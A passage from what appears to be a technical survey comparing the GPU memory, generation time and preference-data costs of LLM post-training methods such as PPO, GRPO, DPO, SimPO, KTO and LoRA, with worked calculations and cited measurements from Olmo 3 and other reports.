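The master copy is needed because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number. A frozen model has no gradients or optimiser, so it needs only the 16-bit weights, which take 2 bytes per parameter. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures of 16 bytes per parameter for a trained model and 2 for a frozen one. Training entirely in 32 bits also takes 16 bytes per parameter, with 4 each for the weights, the gradients and Adam's two averages, but a frozen 32-bit model takes 4 bytes instead of 2.

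### The count for 8 billion parameters

For a model with 8 billion parameters, a trained copy takes 128 GB and a frozen copy 16 GB. If every model in the setup is that size, the totals are:

| Method | Trained | Frozen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model and KL penalty | Policy, critic | Reward model, reference model | 288 GB |
| PPO with a verifier and no KL penalty | Policy, critic | None | 256 GB |
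| GRPO with a reward model and KL term | Policy | Reward model, reference model | 160 GB |
| GRPO with a verifier and no KL term | Policy | None | 128 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 144 GB |
| DPO with cached reference log-probabilities | Policy | None | 128 GB |
| SimPO and ORPO | Policy | None | 128 GB |

A frozen model needs an eighth as much memory as a trained one, so dropping PPO's trained critic cuts its total by 44%, while dropping DPO's frozen reference model cuts its total by only 11%. The models can also differ in size. With a reward model and a critic of 1 billion parameters each, PPO would need 162 GB, about as much as GRPO with a full-sized reward model.

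DPO can train without keeping the reference model in memory. Neither that model nor the responses change, so each reference log-probability needs to be computed only once. For its 70-billion-parameter model, *Tulu 3* ran the initial model over the dataset once, saved the log-probabilities and then trained with only the policy in memory. Storing two 32-bit numbers per pair would take about 2.4 MB for 300,000 pairs, compared with 140 GB for a frozen copy of a 70-billion-parameter model. Caching doesn't work for online DPO, or for PPO and GRPO with a KL penalty, because their responses are new at every step.

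The lightest form of GRPO therefore has the same total as SimPO and ORPO, but GRPO also has to generate responses, which takes extra memory and time.

### What the generation engine adds

In training, a model processes all the tokens of a finished response in one pass, but to generate a new response it runs once per token. Developers usually generate responses with a separate inference engine such as vLLM, which typically has its own 16-bit copy of the policy's weights. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, that copy adds 16 GB.

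The engine also needs a key-value cache. At every layer, attention compares the newest token with all earlier ones through two vectors per earlier token, a key and a value. Storing these vectors saves the engine from recomputing them at each step. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives the size of the cache per token at 16 bits:

$$\text{bytes per token}=2\times\text{layers}\times\text{key-value heads}\times\text{head dimension}\times 2$$

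The first 2 counts the key and the value, and the last 2 is the number of bytes in a 16-bit number. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, which gives 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, per token. (A KiB is 1,024 bytes, and a GiB is about 1.07 GB.) One response of 32,768 tokens therefore fills 4 GiB, as do 16 responses of 2,048 tokens each. A group of 64 responses of 2,048 tokens fills 16 GiB.

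Cache size per token varies widely between architectures, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much memory long responses will need. Qwen3.5-4B has only eight layers with full attention, and *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) puts its cache at 32 KiB per token. At that size, a response of 32,768 tokens takes 1 GiB.

If the engine generates 64 responses of 2,048 tokens at once, its weights and cache add about 33 GB, so the lightest GRPO setup needs about 161 GB, compared with 128 GB for SimPO. The developer can reduce this difference by generating fewer responses at a time, which, as Besta and colleagues point out, requires a smaller cache but takes longer to finish the batch.

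Engines usually reserve their memory in advance. In *How Low Can You Go*, the engine shared each GPU with the GRPO trainer and reserved half of its memory at the start, or 45% on 80 GB cards. Reserving too much can cause failures later in the run. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a run with six engines on separate machines, where the cache initially filled nearly all the remaining memory. At the first weight update, each engine needed 4.83 GiB to receive the new weights but had only 3.3 GiB free, so all six ran out of memory. Lowering the engines' share of each GPU from 92% to 86% left enough room.

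### Activations

Every method also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the training software keeps to compute gradients. Their size depends on how many tokens the software processes at once. A frozen model needs almost no memory for activations, because the software can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them.

*Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* estimates that GRPO on Qwen3.5-4B needs at least 3 GiB of activation memory per 1,024 tokens of context, including the scores for every word in the vocabulary. At that rate, activations take 24 GiB at a context of 8,192 tokens and 384 GiB at 131,072 tokens, compared with 69 GiB for the weights, gradients and optimiser states. The estimate leaves out gradient checkpointing, which most long-context training uses to save memory by keeping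 only some of the activations and recomputing the others during the backward pass.

Checkpointing greatly reduces the memory needed for activations. If the software keeps only the 16-bit input to each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it stores 256 KiB per token, or 2 GiB for 8,192 tokens. The vocabulary scores can then take more memory than the stored layer inputs. Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 vocabulary entries, so 32-bit scores for 8,192 tokens take about 3.9 GiB unless the software computes the loss in smaller pieces.

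GRPO's large groups do not have to be in memory all at once during training. The software can process a few responses at a time and add up their gradients before it updates the policy. The standard DPO implementation joins the chosen and rejected responses into one batch. *Tulu 3* ran them through the model separately to save memory. Together with cached log-probabilities, this reduced peak memory on eight H100 GPUs and left the training losses on Llama 3.1 nearly identical.

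Separate forward passes do not remove all of the overlap. *TeleBoost* (2026), a report on training video models, notes that standard DPO software keeps the activations of both responses until a single backward pass uses them. But once the software has computed the weight that DPO gives the pair, it can process the responses one after the other and hold only one response's activations at a time. The same approach works for SimPO and ORPO.

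### Sharding and offloading

None of the totals for 8-billion-parameter models fits on a single 80 GB GPU, so developers shard the models, or split them across GPUs. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) uses DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, which divides the weights, gradients and optimiser states among the GPUs and collects the weights only for a forward or backward pass. Dividing the totals across eight GPUs gives 36 GB per GPU for PPO, 20 GB for GRPO with a reward model and a reference model, 18 GB for DPO, and 16 GB for SimPO and ORPO.

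Sharding reduces the differences in memory per GPU but doesn't change how the methods rank. Across eight GPUs, the extra 16 GB that DPO needs over SimPO becomes 2 GB per GPU, which will rarely affect the choice of method on 80 GB cards. With only two such cards, the differences are still large. SimPO leaves 32 GB in total for activations and everything else, whereas GRPO with both frozen models leaves none.

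Offloading moves data to the computer's main memory while the GPU isn't using it. Frozen models are good candidates because they need only a forward pass on each batch. Besta and colleagues note that a developer can also store them at lower precision or run them on other machines. At 8 bits, an 8-billion-parameter reference model takes 8 GB instead of 16. Offloading slows training because the data takes time to transfer. In *Reg-DPO* (2025), another study of video models, offloading the reference model and other frozen parts reduced peak memory by about 10 GB but added about a minute to each batch.

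Offloading can also remove most of GRPO's memory disadvantage against single-model methods, because generation and training usually take turns. The master weights and Adam's averages, which make up 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter, are not needed while the engine generates responses. Moving them out of GPU memory frees 96 GB for an 8-billion-parameter policy, about three times what the engine needs in the example with 64 responses. When training resumes, the engine can release its memory, for example through vLLM's sleep mode. Peak memory is then the larger of the two phases instead of their sum, but the system has to move tens of gigabytes back and forth at every step.

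### Measured comparisons

*Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (Li, Xia et al., 2025) gives the standard memory comparison between DPO and a single-model method. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100s, DPO peaked at 77 GB per GPU and SimPO at 69 GB, about 10% less. The DPO software kept the reference model loaded, so caching that model's log-probabilities should remove much of the gap.

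The 10% saving is close to the 11% that the count predicts, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. An evenly sharded reference model would take only 2 GB per GPU, a quarter of the 8 GB difference. The rest probably comes from temporary memory in the reference model's forward passes, or from software that did not divide the model evenly. Most of SimPO's 69 GB peak cannot be model state, since an even share of its 128 GB of model state is only 16 GB per GPU. LMPO, another single-model method in the same comparison, also peaked at 69 GB per GPU, but on four A100s instead of eight H100s. Peak figures from different setups are therefore weak evidence of which method needs less memory.

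A DPO run on eight GPUs in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) used much more memory than a count of its model states would predict. The policy had 8.03 billion parameters and trained with 32-bit weights, so its weights, gradients and optimiser states came to 119.6 GiB, or about 15 GiB per GPU. On each of six GPUs, the software had allocated 16.25 GiB to tensors, close to that prediction. But it had reserved 25.9 GiB, and the system monitor showed 29.4 GiB in use. A developer who provided only enough memory for the model states would have run out.

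*Unlocking the Critic* measured the overhead of updating a PPO critic. The experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, with the models shared among eight 80 GB A100s. One arm used ordinary PPO with a verifier and no KL penalty. The other took both the baseline and the reward from the predictions of a frozen critic from an earlier PPO run.

| | PPO with a trained critic | Same critic, frozen |
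|---|---|---|
| Peak reserved memory per GPU | 32.4 GB | 23.0 GB |
| Peak allocated memory per GPU | 22.0 GB | 18.9 GB |
| Median time per step | 582 seconds | 421 seconds |

Freezing the critic saves 14 bytes per parameter, or 56 GB for 4 billion parameters, which is 7 GB on each GPU. Reserved memory fell by 9.4 GB, and *Unlocking the Critic* attributes the other 2.4 GB to activations from the critic's backward pass. However, allocated memory, which tensors actually occupy, fell by only 3.1 GB. Reserved memory also includes space that the software has claimed but is not using, so the close match with the calculated saving may be partly due to how the software managed its memory.

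The run with the frozen critic still stores the critic's weights and runs it on every response, so GRPO, which has no critic, would save more than this comparison shows. By the same count, removing the weights would free about 1 GB more per GPU. The critic's forward pass added 37 seconds to each step. Training the critic also took 800 steps of ordinary PPO, so a developer starting without one would still need the larger amount of memory.

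Some measured differences in GPU memory come from the software and settings rather than the algorithm. In a small-scale comparison, *OR Else* (2026) found that PPO used about 5.5 to 6 GB during training and GRPO about 4 GB. But the GRPO software moved most of the reward model to main memory and limited responses to 64 tokens, while the PPO software kept the reward model on the GPU and allowed 128 tokens. *OR Else* warns against interpreting the result as an advantage of GRPO.

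### What LoRA changes

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the ranking more than sharding or offloading does. It freezes the model's original weights and trains an adapter, made up of two small matrices for each selected weight matrix. When the model runs, it adds the product of the two matrices to the original weights. Only the adapter needs gradients and optimiser states. LoRA therefore reduces the memory used by optimiser states, which *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training system, identifies as the largest use of GPU memory in full training.

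An adapter with 100 million parameters takes about 1.6 GB to train. With a frozen 8-billion-parameter base model, the total is 17.6 GB, instead of 128 GB for training all the parameters. If training starts with a new adapter on the supervised model, switching the adapter off restores that model exactly. DPO, and GRPO with a KL term, can then use it as the reference model without storing a separate copy.

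Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, extended the idea to PPO. The critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model, so switching off the critic's adapter gives back the reward model, much as switching off the policy's adapter gives back the reference model. PPO then needs two base models instead of four. For 8 billion parameters and adapters of 100 million, the count becomes:

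| Method | Full training | LoRA, with base models reused |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model and KL penalty | 288 GB | 35 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model and KL term | 160 GB | 34 GB |
| GRPO with a verifier, with or without a KL term | 144 or 128 GB | 18 GB |
| DPO | 144 GB | 18 GB |
| SimPO and ORPO | 128 GB | 18 GB |

With adapters, DPO no longer needs more memory than SimPO or ORPO. When PPO and GRPO both use a reward model, PPO needs only slightly more memory than GRPO, because both load that model and PPO's critic is just an adapter on it. The extra memory holds the activations for the critic's backward pass. If a verifier replaces the reward model, GRPO keeps its advantage because it doesn't need a second base model. SimPO users can also reuse the base model to measure drift from the starting point, which takes an additional forward pass but no additional model.

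Santacroce and colleagues tested these savings on Llama 7B with 80 GB A100s. PPO with LoRA and four separate base models used 53.2 GB for the models alone, and only one response per batch fitted in memory. Reusing the base models saved about 20% of total memory with no loss of quality. They then trained one base model to serve as both language model and reward model, with separate adapters for the policy and the critic. This reduced the memory used by the models to 15.9 GB and made room for four responses per batch.

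Whether sharing a single base model harms the results seems to depend on the model's size. With GPT-4 as the judge, the shared version of Llama 7B had an average win rate of 55.5%, against 50.7% for ordinary PPO with LoRA. On the smaller OPT 1.3B, the shared version had a lower win rate, 52.3% against 56.6%. Using one adapter for both the policy and the critic did worse on both models, so the small additional memory saving is not worth it.

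LoRA also makes it easier to share weights between the trainer and the generation engine, because the base model never changes. *EpiLoRA* (2026) uses one copy of the base model for both and stores it at 8 bits, which let a 27-billion-parameter model train on a single 48 GB GPU. On a 9-billion-parameter model, releasing the key-value cache during training left room for a 21 GiB cache during generation, up from 10 GiB. Neither change measurably slowed runs with responses of 2,048 tokens. However, in one configuration with a single shared copy, accuracy ended 3.4 points below that of a 16-bit run.

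LoRA doesn't reduce activation memory in the same way, because gradients still have to pass through the whole base model to reach the adapters. In the Qwen3.5-4B estimates, LoRA cuts the fixed part of GRPO's memory from 69 to 19 GiB but leaves the 3 GiB per 1,024 tokens unchanged. Total memory falls by more than half at a context of 8,192 tokens but by only 11% at 131,072. For very long responses, checkpointing matters more than the choice between LoRA and full training.

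The evidence on LoRA's quality is mostly favourable. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites work in which LoRA performed about as well as full training in reinforcement learning, even with very small adapters. One explanation is that reinforcement learning gives the model relatively little new information to store. However, LoRA may need more steps. In *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training*, Qwen3.5-4B was trained on mathematics with GRPO, and validation accuracy peaked at step 16 with full training and at step 64 with LoRA. The two runs used different learning rates, so the fourfold difference may not hold elsewhere. Extra steps matter most for on-policy methods, which have to generate new responses at each one.

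## What it costs to generate responses during training

In on-policy training, generating responses usually takes longer than updating the model on them. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generation took about 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of the time in each training step. Offline methods don't spend this time during training, but someone still has to generate the responses beforehand.

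### Why generation is slow

A model runs once for each token it generates, so a 10,000-token response takes 10,000 runs in sequence, while training on it takes a single pass. Each run spends most of its time reading memory. To generate one token of a single response, a GPU has to read every weight in the model, or 16 GB for 8 billion 16-bit parameters. An H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so each token takes at least 4.8 milliseconds and the whole response at least 48 seconds. Leaving out attention, a training pass over the same response takes roughly 480 trillion arithmetic operations, which an H100 at full speed could finish in half a second.

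Engines recover much of the difference by generating many responses at once, because each read of the weights then yields a token for every response. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026), a study of how to schedule generation, found that an engine with 256 responses in progress generated each one at half the speed of a response generated alone, so its total throughput was 128 times as high. Most of this gain disappears towards the end of a batch, when only a few long responses are still running.

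Besta and colleagues compare the methods by work, which is the total number of operations, and depth, which is the longest chain of operations that must run in order. Depth limits the speed however many GPUs are available. Generating a response of *T* tokens has a depth of about *T* forward passes. PPO and GRPO both do this in every training step, so dropping the critic, as GRPO does, doesn't remove the chain. DPO's training loop avoids it because the policy and the reference model only process finished responses. SimPO and ORPO avoid it too.

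The number of operations is a poor guide to how long on-policy training will take. Generating a response takes roughly as many operations as one forward pass over its tokens, while a policy update takes about three times as many, so judging by operations alone, updates would seem to take longer than generation.

### Generation and training in Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3 published unusually detailed figures for their reasoning models, whose responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning:

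| Model | Nodes for training | Nodes for generation | Generation compute relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 8 | 20 | About 5 times |
| 7 billion parameters | 2 | 7 | About 14 times |

The developers calculated the ratios in the last column, counting the training nodes only while those nodes were busy. The trainer spent about 75% of its time waiting for data, so the 7B model's 2 training nodes count as about half a node. Dividing its 7 generation nodes by 0.5 gives the ratio of 14. The same calculation gives 10 for the 32B model, so the published figure of 5 may be too low.

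In one representative run, each step took 1,000 seconds. Generation ran for the whole step, while training ran in parallel and took 125 seconds. Generation would have had to become eight times faster before training limited the pace. The developers gave the trainer only as many GPUs as it needed to fit in memory and did not try to speed it up, because faster training would not have shortened the step.

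Changing how the engines handled batches produced a much larger gain. In static batching, an engine accepts no new prompts until every response in the current batch has ended, so the slots of shorter responses stay empty while the longest one finishes. The wasted share is the longest length minus the mean length, divided by the longest. With a mean of 14,628 tokens and a longest response that reaches the 32,000-token limit, the share is 54%. Continuous batching avoids this waste by starting a new response as soon as an old one ends.

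Weight updates also interrupt generation. Ordinarily, each engine finishes all its responses, clears its key-value cache and loads the new policy. With in-flight updates, the engine loads the new weights while responses are in progress and continues from the existing cache, so one response can contain tokens from several versions of the policy. Olmo 3's developers saw no loss of accuracy from this, though stale samples can affect quality in other settings. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on another large training run, describes the same combination of continuous batching and in-flight updates, with a short pause while the engines receive the weights.

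Olmo 3's developers measured each change in a two-hour test with eight A100s generating and eight training:

| Generation system | Tokens per second | Memory bandwidth used |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 system | 881 | 12.9% |
| With continuous batching | 975 | 14.3% |
| With better threading as well | 1,358 | 19.9% |
| With in-flight updates as well | 2,949 | 43.2% |

Continuous batching raised throughput by only 11%, far less than a waste of 54% would suggest, partly because the first version supplied prompts too slowly, which the threading changes fixed. The engines probably also kept emptying at every weight update until in-flight updates removed that wait and more than doubled the speed. Even the final system used only 1% of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity and 43% of their memory bandwidth, as expected when reading memory is the main limit. In full training, one pass over the data for the 7B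 model took 14 days on 9 nodes before these changes. With continuous batching and in-flight updates, it took 7 days on 5 nodes, which is 72% fewer node-days.

### Waiting for the longest response

A trainer that needs a complete batch has to wait for the longest response in it. *BatchGen* (2026) describes runs with 256 responses per step in which finishing the last eight or fewer took 30% to 80% of the generation time. Assigning responses to engines more cleverly helps little. In the scheduling study, Gholipour and colleagues tried a dispatcher that knew the length of every response in advance, and its finishing time was within 0.2% of the ordinary dispatcher's.

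Their own system moves responses between engines mid-generation. It also stops a long response once enough others in its GRPO group have finished, and leaves the unfinished text out of the loss. This shortened training steps by 21% to 22% on long reasoning tasks, with comparable or higher reward over 300 steps. Stopping the longest responses could in principle bias training against problems that need long solutions, and 300 steps may be too few to reveal that bias.

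Another option is to score unfinished responses. Li and colleagues did this with their frozen critic, under a 4,096-token limit that cut off about half the responses. The run reached higher validation accuracy than ordinary PPO under the same limit and used 19% fewer GPU-hours. Because both runs had the same limit, the saving probably came mainly from not training the critic.

Asynchronous training lets the trainer train on slightly older responses while new ones are being generated. This shortens the trainer's wait but does not keep the generation engines busy. In one of the scheduling study's workloads, the engines were idle for 17% of the generation period with synchronous training and 27% when the trainer could use responses up to two steps old. The system had more responses in progress at once, but it assigned each one to a fixed engine, so some engines built up queues while others ran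 out of work.

### Response length, group size and tools

The number of tokens generated in each step is the number of prompts times the group size times the mean response length. With 128 prompts, groups of 8 and chat replies of 300 tokens, a step generates about 307,000 tokens. Reasoning responses of 10,000 tokens raise that to 10.2 million, and also increasing the group size to 64 raises it to 82 million.

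Generation time also depends on how much the lengths vary. These measurements from the scheduling study all used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and four engines:

| Workload | Median tokens | 99th percentile | Generation per step | Share of step time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short replies with a long tail | 77 | 2,664 | 90 seconds | 50% |
| Mixed tasks | 366 | 6,269 | 238 seconds | 76% |
| Competition mathematics, 8K limit | 5,434 | 8,192 | 645 seconds | 66% |

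Generation took the most time in the mathematics workload, but it took up the largest share of each step in the mixed workload. Most of the mathematics responses were long, so training on them took a long time too. In the mixed workload, most responses were short, but the batch had to wait for a few long ones to finish. Developers who train on short replies should therefore consider the longest responses as well as the average when estimating generation time.

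Generation time grows more slowly than the number of tokens as groups get larger, provided the engine has room to generate the extra responses alongside the others. Once the key-value cache is full, additional responses have to wait. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared groups of 5 and 64 on school mathematics problems and found similar final performance. Training with larger groups improved the model more per training example, but smaller groups improved it more per unit of computation early in training. A group in which every answer gets the same score takes as much computation to generate as any other group of similar length, but its advantages are all zero.

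Online DPO can require generating as many responses as GRPO. It trains on only two responses per prompt, which Lanchantin and colleagues say saves memory, but if the developer picks those two from a group of eight, the engine still has to generate all eight.

Generation takes longer for agents that use tools, because the model has to wait for each tool to run and then process its output before continuing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on software repair tasks. Generation, including the tool calls, took 81.8% of the time even with four times as many GPUs as training had. Going from 16 to 24 generation GPUs shortened generation by only 10.3%. They estimated that with unlimited GPUs and one task per engine, generation would still take 216 seconds per step, compared with 164 for training, because each agent's actions have to happen in order.

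With a 30-billion-parameter model on the same kind of task, new text made up 3% of the tokens in a measured interval, but generating it took 74% of the time. The other 97% were input, such as files and test logs, which the model can process in parallel.

Faster GPUs don't shorten the time agents spend waiting for tools. On a set of terminal tasks, *ObsSpec* (2026) found that agents spent 47.1% of their time waiting for commands to run. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) timed sequences of 150 actions on four kinds of execution system, excluding the model's own time. The fastest took 23.4 seconds per sequence and the slowest 42.5, a difference of 5,316 hours of machine time over a million sequences. Their employer, Daytona, sells such systems and so has an interest in the comparison, but the same calculation applies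 to any measured delay.

### Who generates the data for offline training

Offline training moves generation to an earlier stage. In nearly all current preference sets, language models generated both responses in each pair. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, the DPO data covered 200,000 prompts, with a chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Generating responses before training is easier to do efficiently than generating them during training, because all the prompts are available from the start and the weights never change. The inference engines can therefore run full batches until the end.

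The larger saving comes from reusing the data. Let *G* be the cost of generating and judging a dataset once, *D* the cost of one offline training run on it, and *O* the cost of one on-policy run. After *N* runs, the offline total is G + N·D and the on-policy total is N·O. The two are equal when

$$N=\frac{G}{O-D}$$

If an on-policy run generates and scores as many responses as the dataset contains, at the same efficiency, then *O* = *G* + *D*, and the on-policy and offline totals are equal after one run. Each further run adds *G* less to the offline total than to the on-policy total.

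The more compute a preference dataset takes to build, the more training runs must reuse it before offline training saves compute overall. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a DPO run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that took 4 hours and 20 minutes on four A100s, or about 17 GPU-hours. Suppose an on-policy run on the same model takes 67 GPU-hours, 50 of them for generating and scoring responses. If building the offline dataset also takes 50 GPU-hours, the two methods use the same total compute after one run. If several models write candidates for each prompt and a large model judges them all, the dataset might take 500 GPU-hours, and the totals are equal after ten runs. A developer who downloads a public dataset spends almost no compute on building it, so offline training uses less compute from the first run.

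Measured costs are available for a related method. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-OPD*, trained coding agents by distillation, in which a larger model scores every token that a smaller one writes. Their offline version generated the smaller model's responses once, before training. With the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, generation took 176 GPU-hours, scoring 48 and training 192, while the online version took 1,024 in total. With GLM-4.5-Air, the offline stages took 368, 160 and 240 GPU-hours, and the online version 2,808. If every further run could reuse the same scored responses, the totals in GPU-hours would be:

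| Runs | Qwen, offline | Qwen, online | GLM, offline | GLM, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 416 | 1,024 | 768 | 2,808 |
| 5 | 1,184 | 5,120 | 1,728 | 14,040 |
| 20 | 4,064 | 20,480 | 5,328 | 56,160 |

The offline version used less GPU time even for a single run, partly because generation, scoring and training could take turns on the same GPUs. The online version needed twice as many GPUs at its peak. The ratio could be different for online preference training, which doesn't need a larger model to score each token. The offline version improved on the starting models, but how its accuracy compared with the online version's depended on the benchmark.

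The calculation also assumes that the data stays useful. A developer can reuse one dataset to test learning rates, values of β or different offline losses on the same starting model. When that model changes, the old responses match it less well, and generating new ones adds another *G*. On-policy training can reduce the difference by reusing responses too. *ReFlow* (2026), for example, stores responses in a buffer, trains on them in several later steps, and filters them to limit how outdated they become.

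The time and hardware each run needs also limit how many settings a developer can try. For the 32B reasoning model in Olmo 3, a full sweep of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per job. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days on 224 GPUs. Testing every dataset and algorithm at this scale was too slow and expensive, so the developers worked out the data mixture on the 7B model and used it unchanged for the 32B one.

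## What data each method needs and how to collect it

DPO, SimPO and ORPO need a complete set of preference pairs before training starts. On-policy methods can start with just prompts and a way to score the policy's responses.

| Method | What each example contains | What scores responses during training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, SimPO, ORPO | A prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response | Nothing |
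| KTO | A prompt, one response and a label of good or bad | Nothing |
| PPO, GRPO and online DPO, open-ended tasks | A prompt | A reward model or a judge model |
| PPO, GRPO and online DPO, checkable tasks | A prompt with a reference answer or tests | A verifier |

Training a reward model also takes preference pairs, but the model can then score new responses to prompts that nobody has labelled.

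Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed the need for pairs from offline training. Their method compares the log-ratio of each response, h(y) in the DPO loss, with a reference point instead of with a second response. Training maximises the average of this value:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y)-z_0\,]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,z_0-h(y)\,]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

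The reference point z₀ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The developer sets the weights λ_D for desirable outputs and λ_U for undesirable ones. If users of a product click thumbs-down ten times as often as thumbs-up, setting λ_D to ten times λ_U gives the thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples equal total weight.

Ethayarajh and colleagues split *n* preference pairs into 2*n* single examples, each labelled good or bad, and trained KTO on them. KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and it matched DPO even after they removed up to 90% of the good examples. A company can therefore train on logged user ratings without asking anyone to compare responses. KTO still uses a reference model, so it reduces labelling effort but not memory use.

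### What labels cost and how reliable they are

A human preference label costs about $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A label from a large language model costs less than $0.01. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that GPT-4o's judgements for the 271,000 prompts in Tülu 3's preference data cost about $10,000, or just under 4 cents per prompt. One human comparison per prompt would have cost at least $271,000.

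Simpler judgements are cheaper, whether people or models make them. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports labelling costs from an experiment on detecting hate speech in TikTok comments. Human labels for 5,000 comments cost $416, or 8.3 cents each, while GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about 0.1 cents each. Preference labels cost more than this because comparing two long responses takes more work than classifying a comment.

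People are also too slow to score responses during training. Judging by its pay rate of £9 an hour, the hate-speech experiment needed about 26 hours of labelling, or 19 seconds per comment. At that speed, one worker would need over five hours to label the 1,024 responses in a training step with 128 prompts and groups of 8, whereas Olmo 3's training steps took 1,000 seconds. On-policy training therefore usually uses human judgements through a reward model, while a judge model or a verifier can score responses as they arrive. *Olmo 3* ran its code tests on a cloud service so that checking did not delay training.

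Human labels are expensive but still noisy. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labellers have no settled opinion and form one from the wording of the question. When they removed the least consistent labellers from existing data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Buyers and users of such data often cannot check for this problem. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers gave no statistics on agreement between labellers in their methods sections.

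How much worse AI labels are than human labels depends on the task. *RLTHF* (2025) compared DPO policies trained on human labels and on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses, measuring how often each policy beat the supervised model. On general dialogue, the win rate was 55.7% with human labels and 49.2% with AI labels, which is no improvement on the supervised model. On summaries, the win rates were 60.2% and 59.2%.

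Mixing human and model labels worked best in the same experiments. The developers used human labels for a targeted 6% or 7% of the data, trained a reward model on the corrected labels and used it to relabel all the data. The resulting policies beat those trained entirely on human labels. Adding the same number of human labels at random did less well, so it matters which examples people check. However, a language model judged the final win rates, and it may favour policies trained on labels from other models.

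Programs give the cheapest and most consistent labels, but someone has to supply the reference answers or tests. For coding problems without suitable tests, *Olmo 3* used a model to rewrite the problem and write a solution and tests. It kept the problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests that failed. This would miss an error shared by the solution and a test. For instruction following, its programs checked up to five constraints per prompt and rewarded a response only if it met all of them.

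### Ways to build preference pairs

The traditional way to collect preference data is to have a person rank several responses to the same prompt. Ranking takes less effort than comparing each pair separately, because a ranking of four responses yields six pairs. Most current pipelines have a language model do the ranking. In Tülu 3's pipeline, several strong models answered each prompt and GPT-4o scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and a lower-scoring one the rejected response.

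This approach can fail when every model in the pool is good. Olmo 3's developers updated the pipeline they had used for OLMo 2 with a better judge and newer models, and the results did not improve. They suspected that the chosen and rejected responses had become too alike, so they deliberately lowered the quality of the rejected ones. These are the average benchmark scores of a 7-billion-parameter chat model after DPO on each version:

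| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's preference data | 55.5 |
| Updated judge and model pool | 55.4 |
| Weak models always included in the pool | 56.3 |
| Worst response also used as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| A strong model's response over a weak model's, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and strong-over-weak pairs together | 60.4 |

The two changes to the rejected responses added 2 points, while the better judge and newer models had added nothing. Pairing a strong model's responses with a weak model's did about as well without a judge. Using both kinds of pair worked better than using either alone, and each kind helped on different benchmarks.

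A developer can also build a fixed set of pairs from the best and worst of the starting model's samples for each prompt, selected as in online DPO. Two samples from one model can be very similar. Drawing more samples per prompt widens the gap between best and worst but requires generating more text.

Chosen responses tend to be longer than rejected ones, whether a judge picks them or they come from the larger model. In a fifth of Olmo 3's judged pairs, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer, and in a fifth of its strong-over-weak pairs, at least 564 tokens longer. DPO then teaches the model to write longer responses as well as better ones. For chat prompts, the developers kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the model performed better after the reinforcement learning that followed.

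More preference pairs do not always help. Olmo 3's scores on a chat benchmark and a logic benchmark peaked at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while its scores on AIME 2024 were still rising at that point. The developers treated dataset size as a setting to tune, like the learning rate. The effect of choosing prompts by subject is also hard to predict, since adding more coding prompts lowered the coding scores.

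### Delta learning

Geng and colleagues call the strong-over-weak approach delta learning. They hypothesise that preference training depends mainly on the difference in quality between the two responses. If so, a pair can improve the model even if the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes, or somewhat worse.

They first tested this on something easy to count. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model put an average of 5.9 bold section headings in each response. They trained it on responses with fewer headings than that:

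| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
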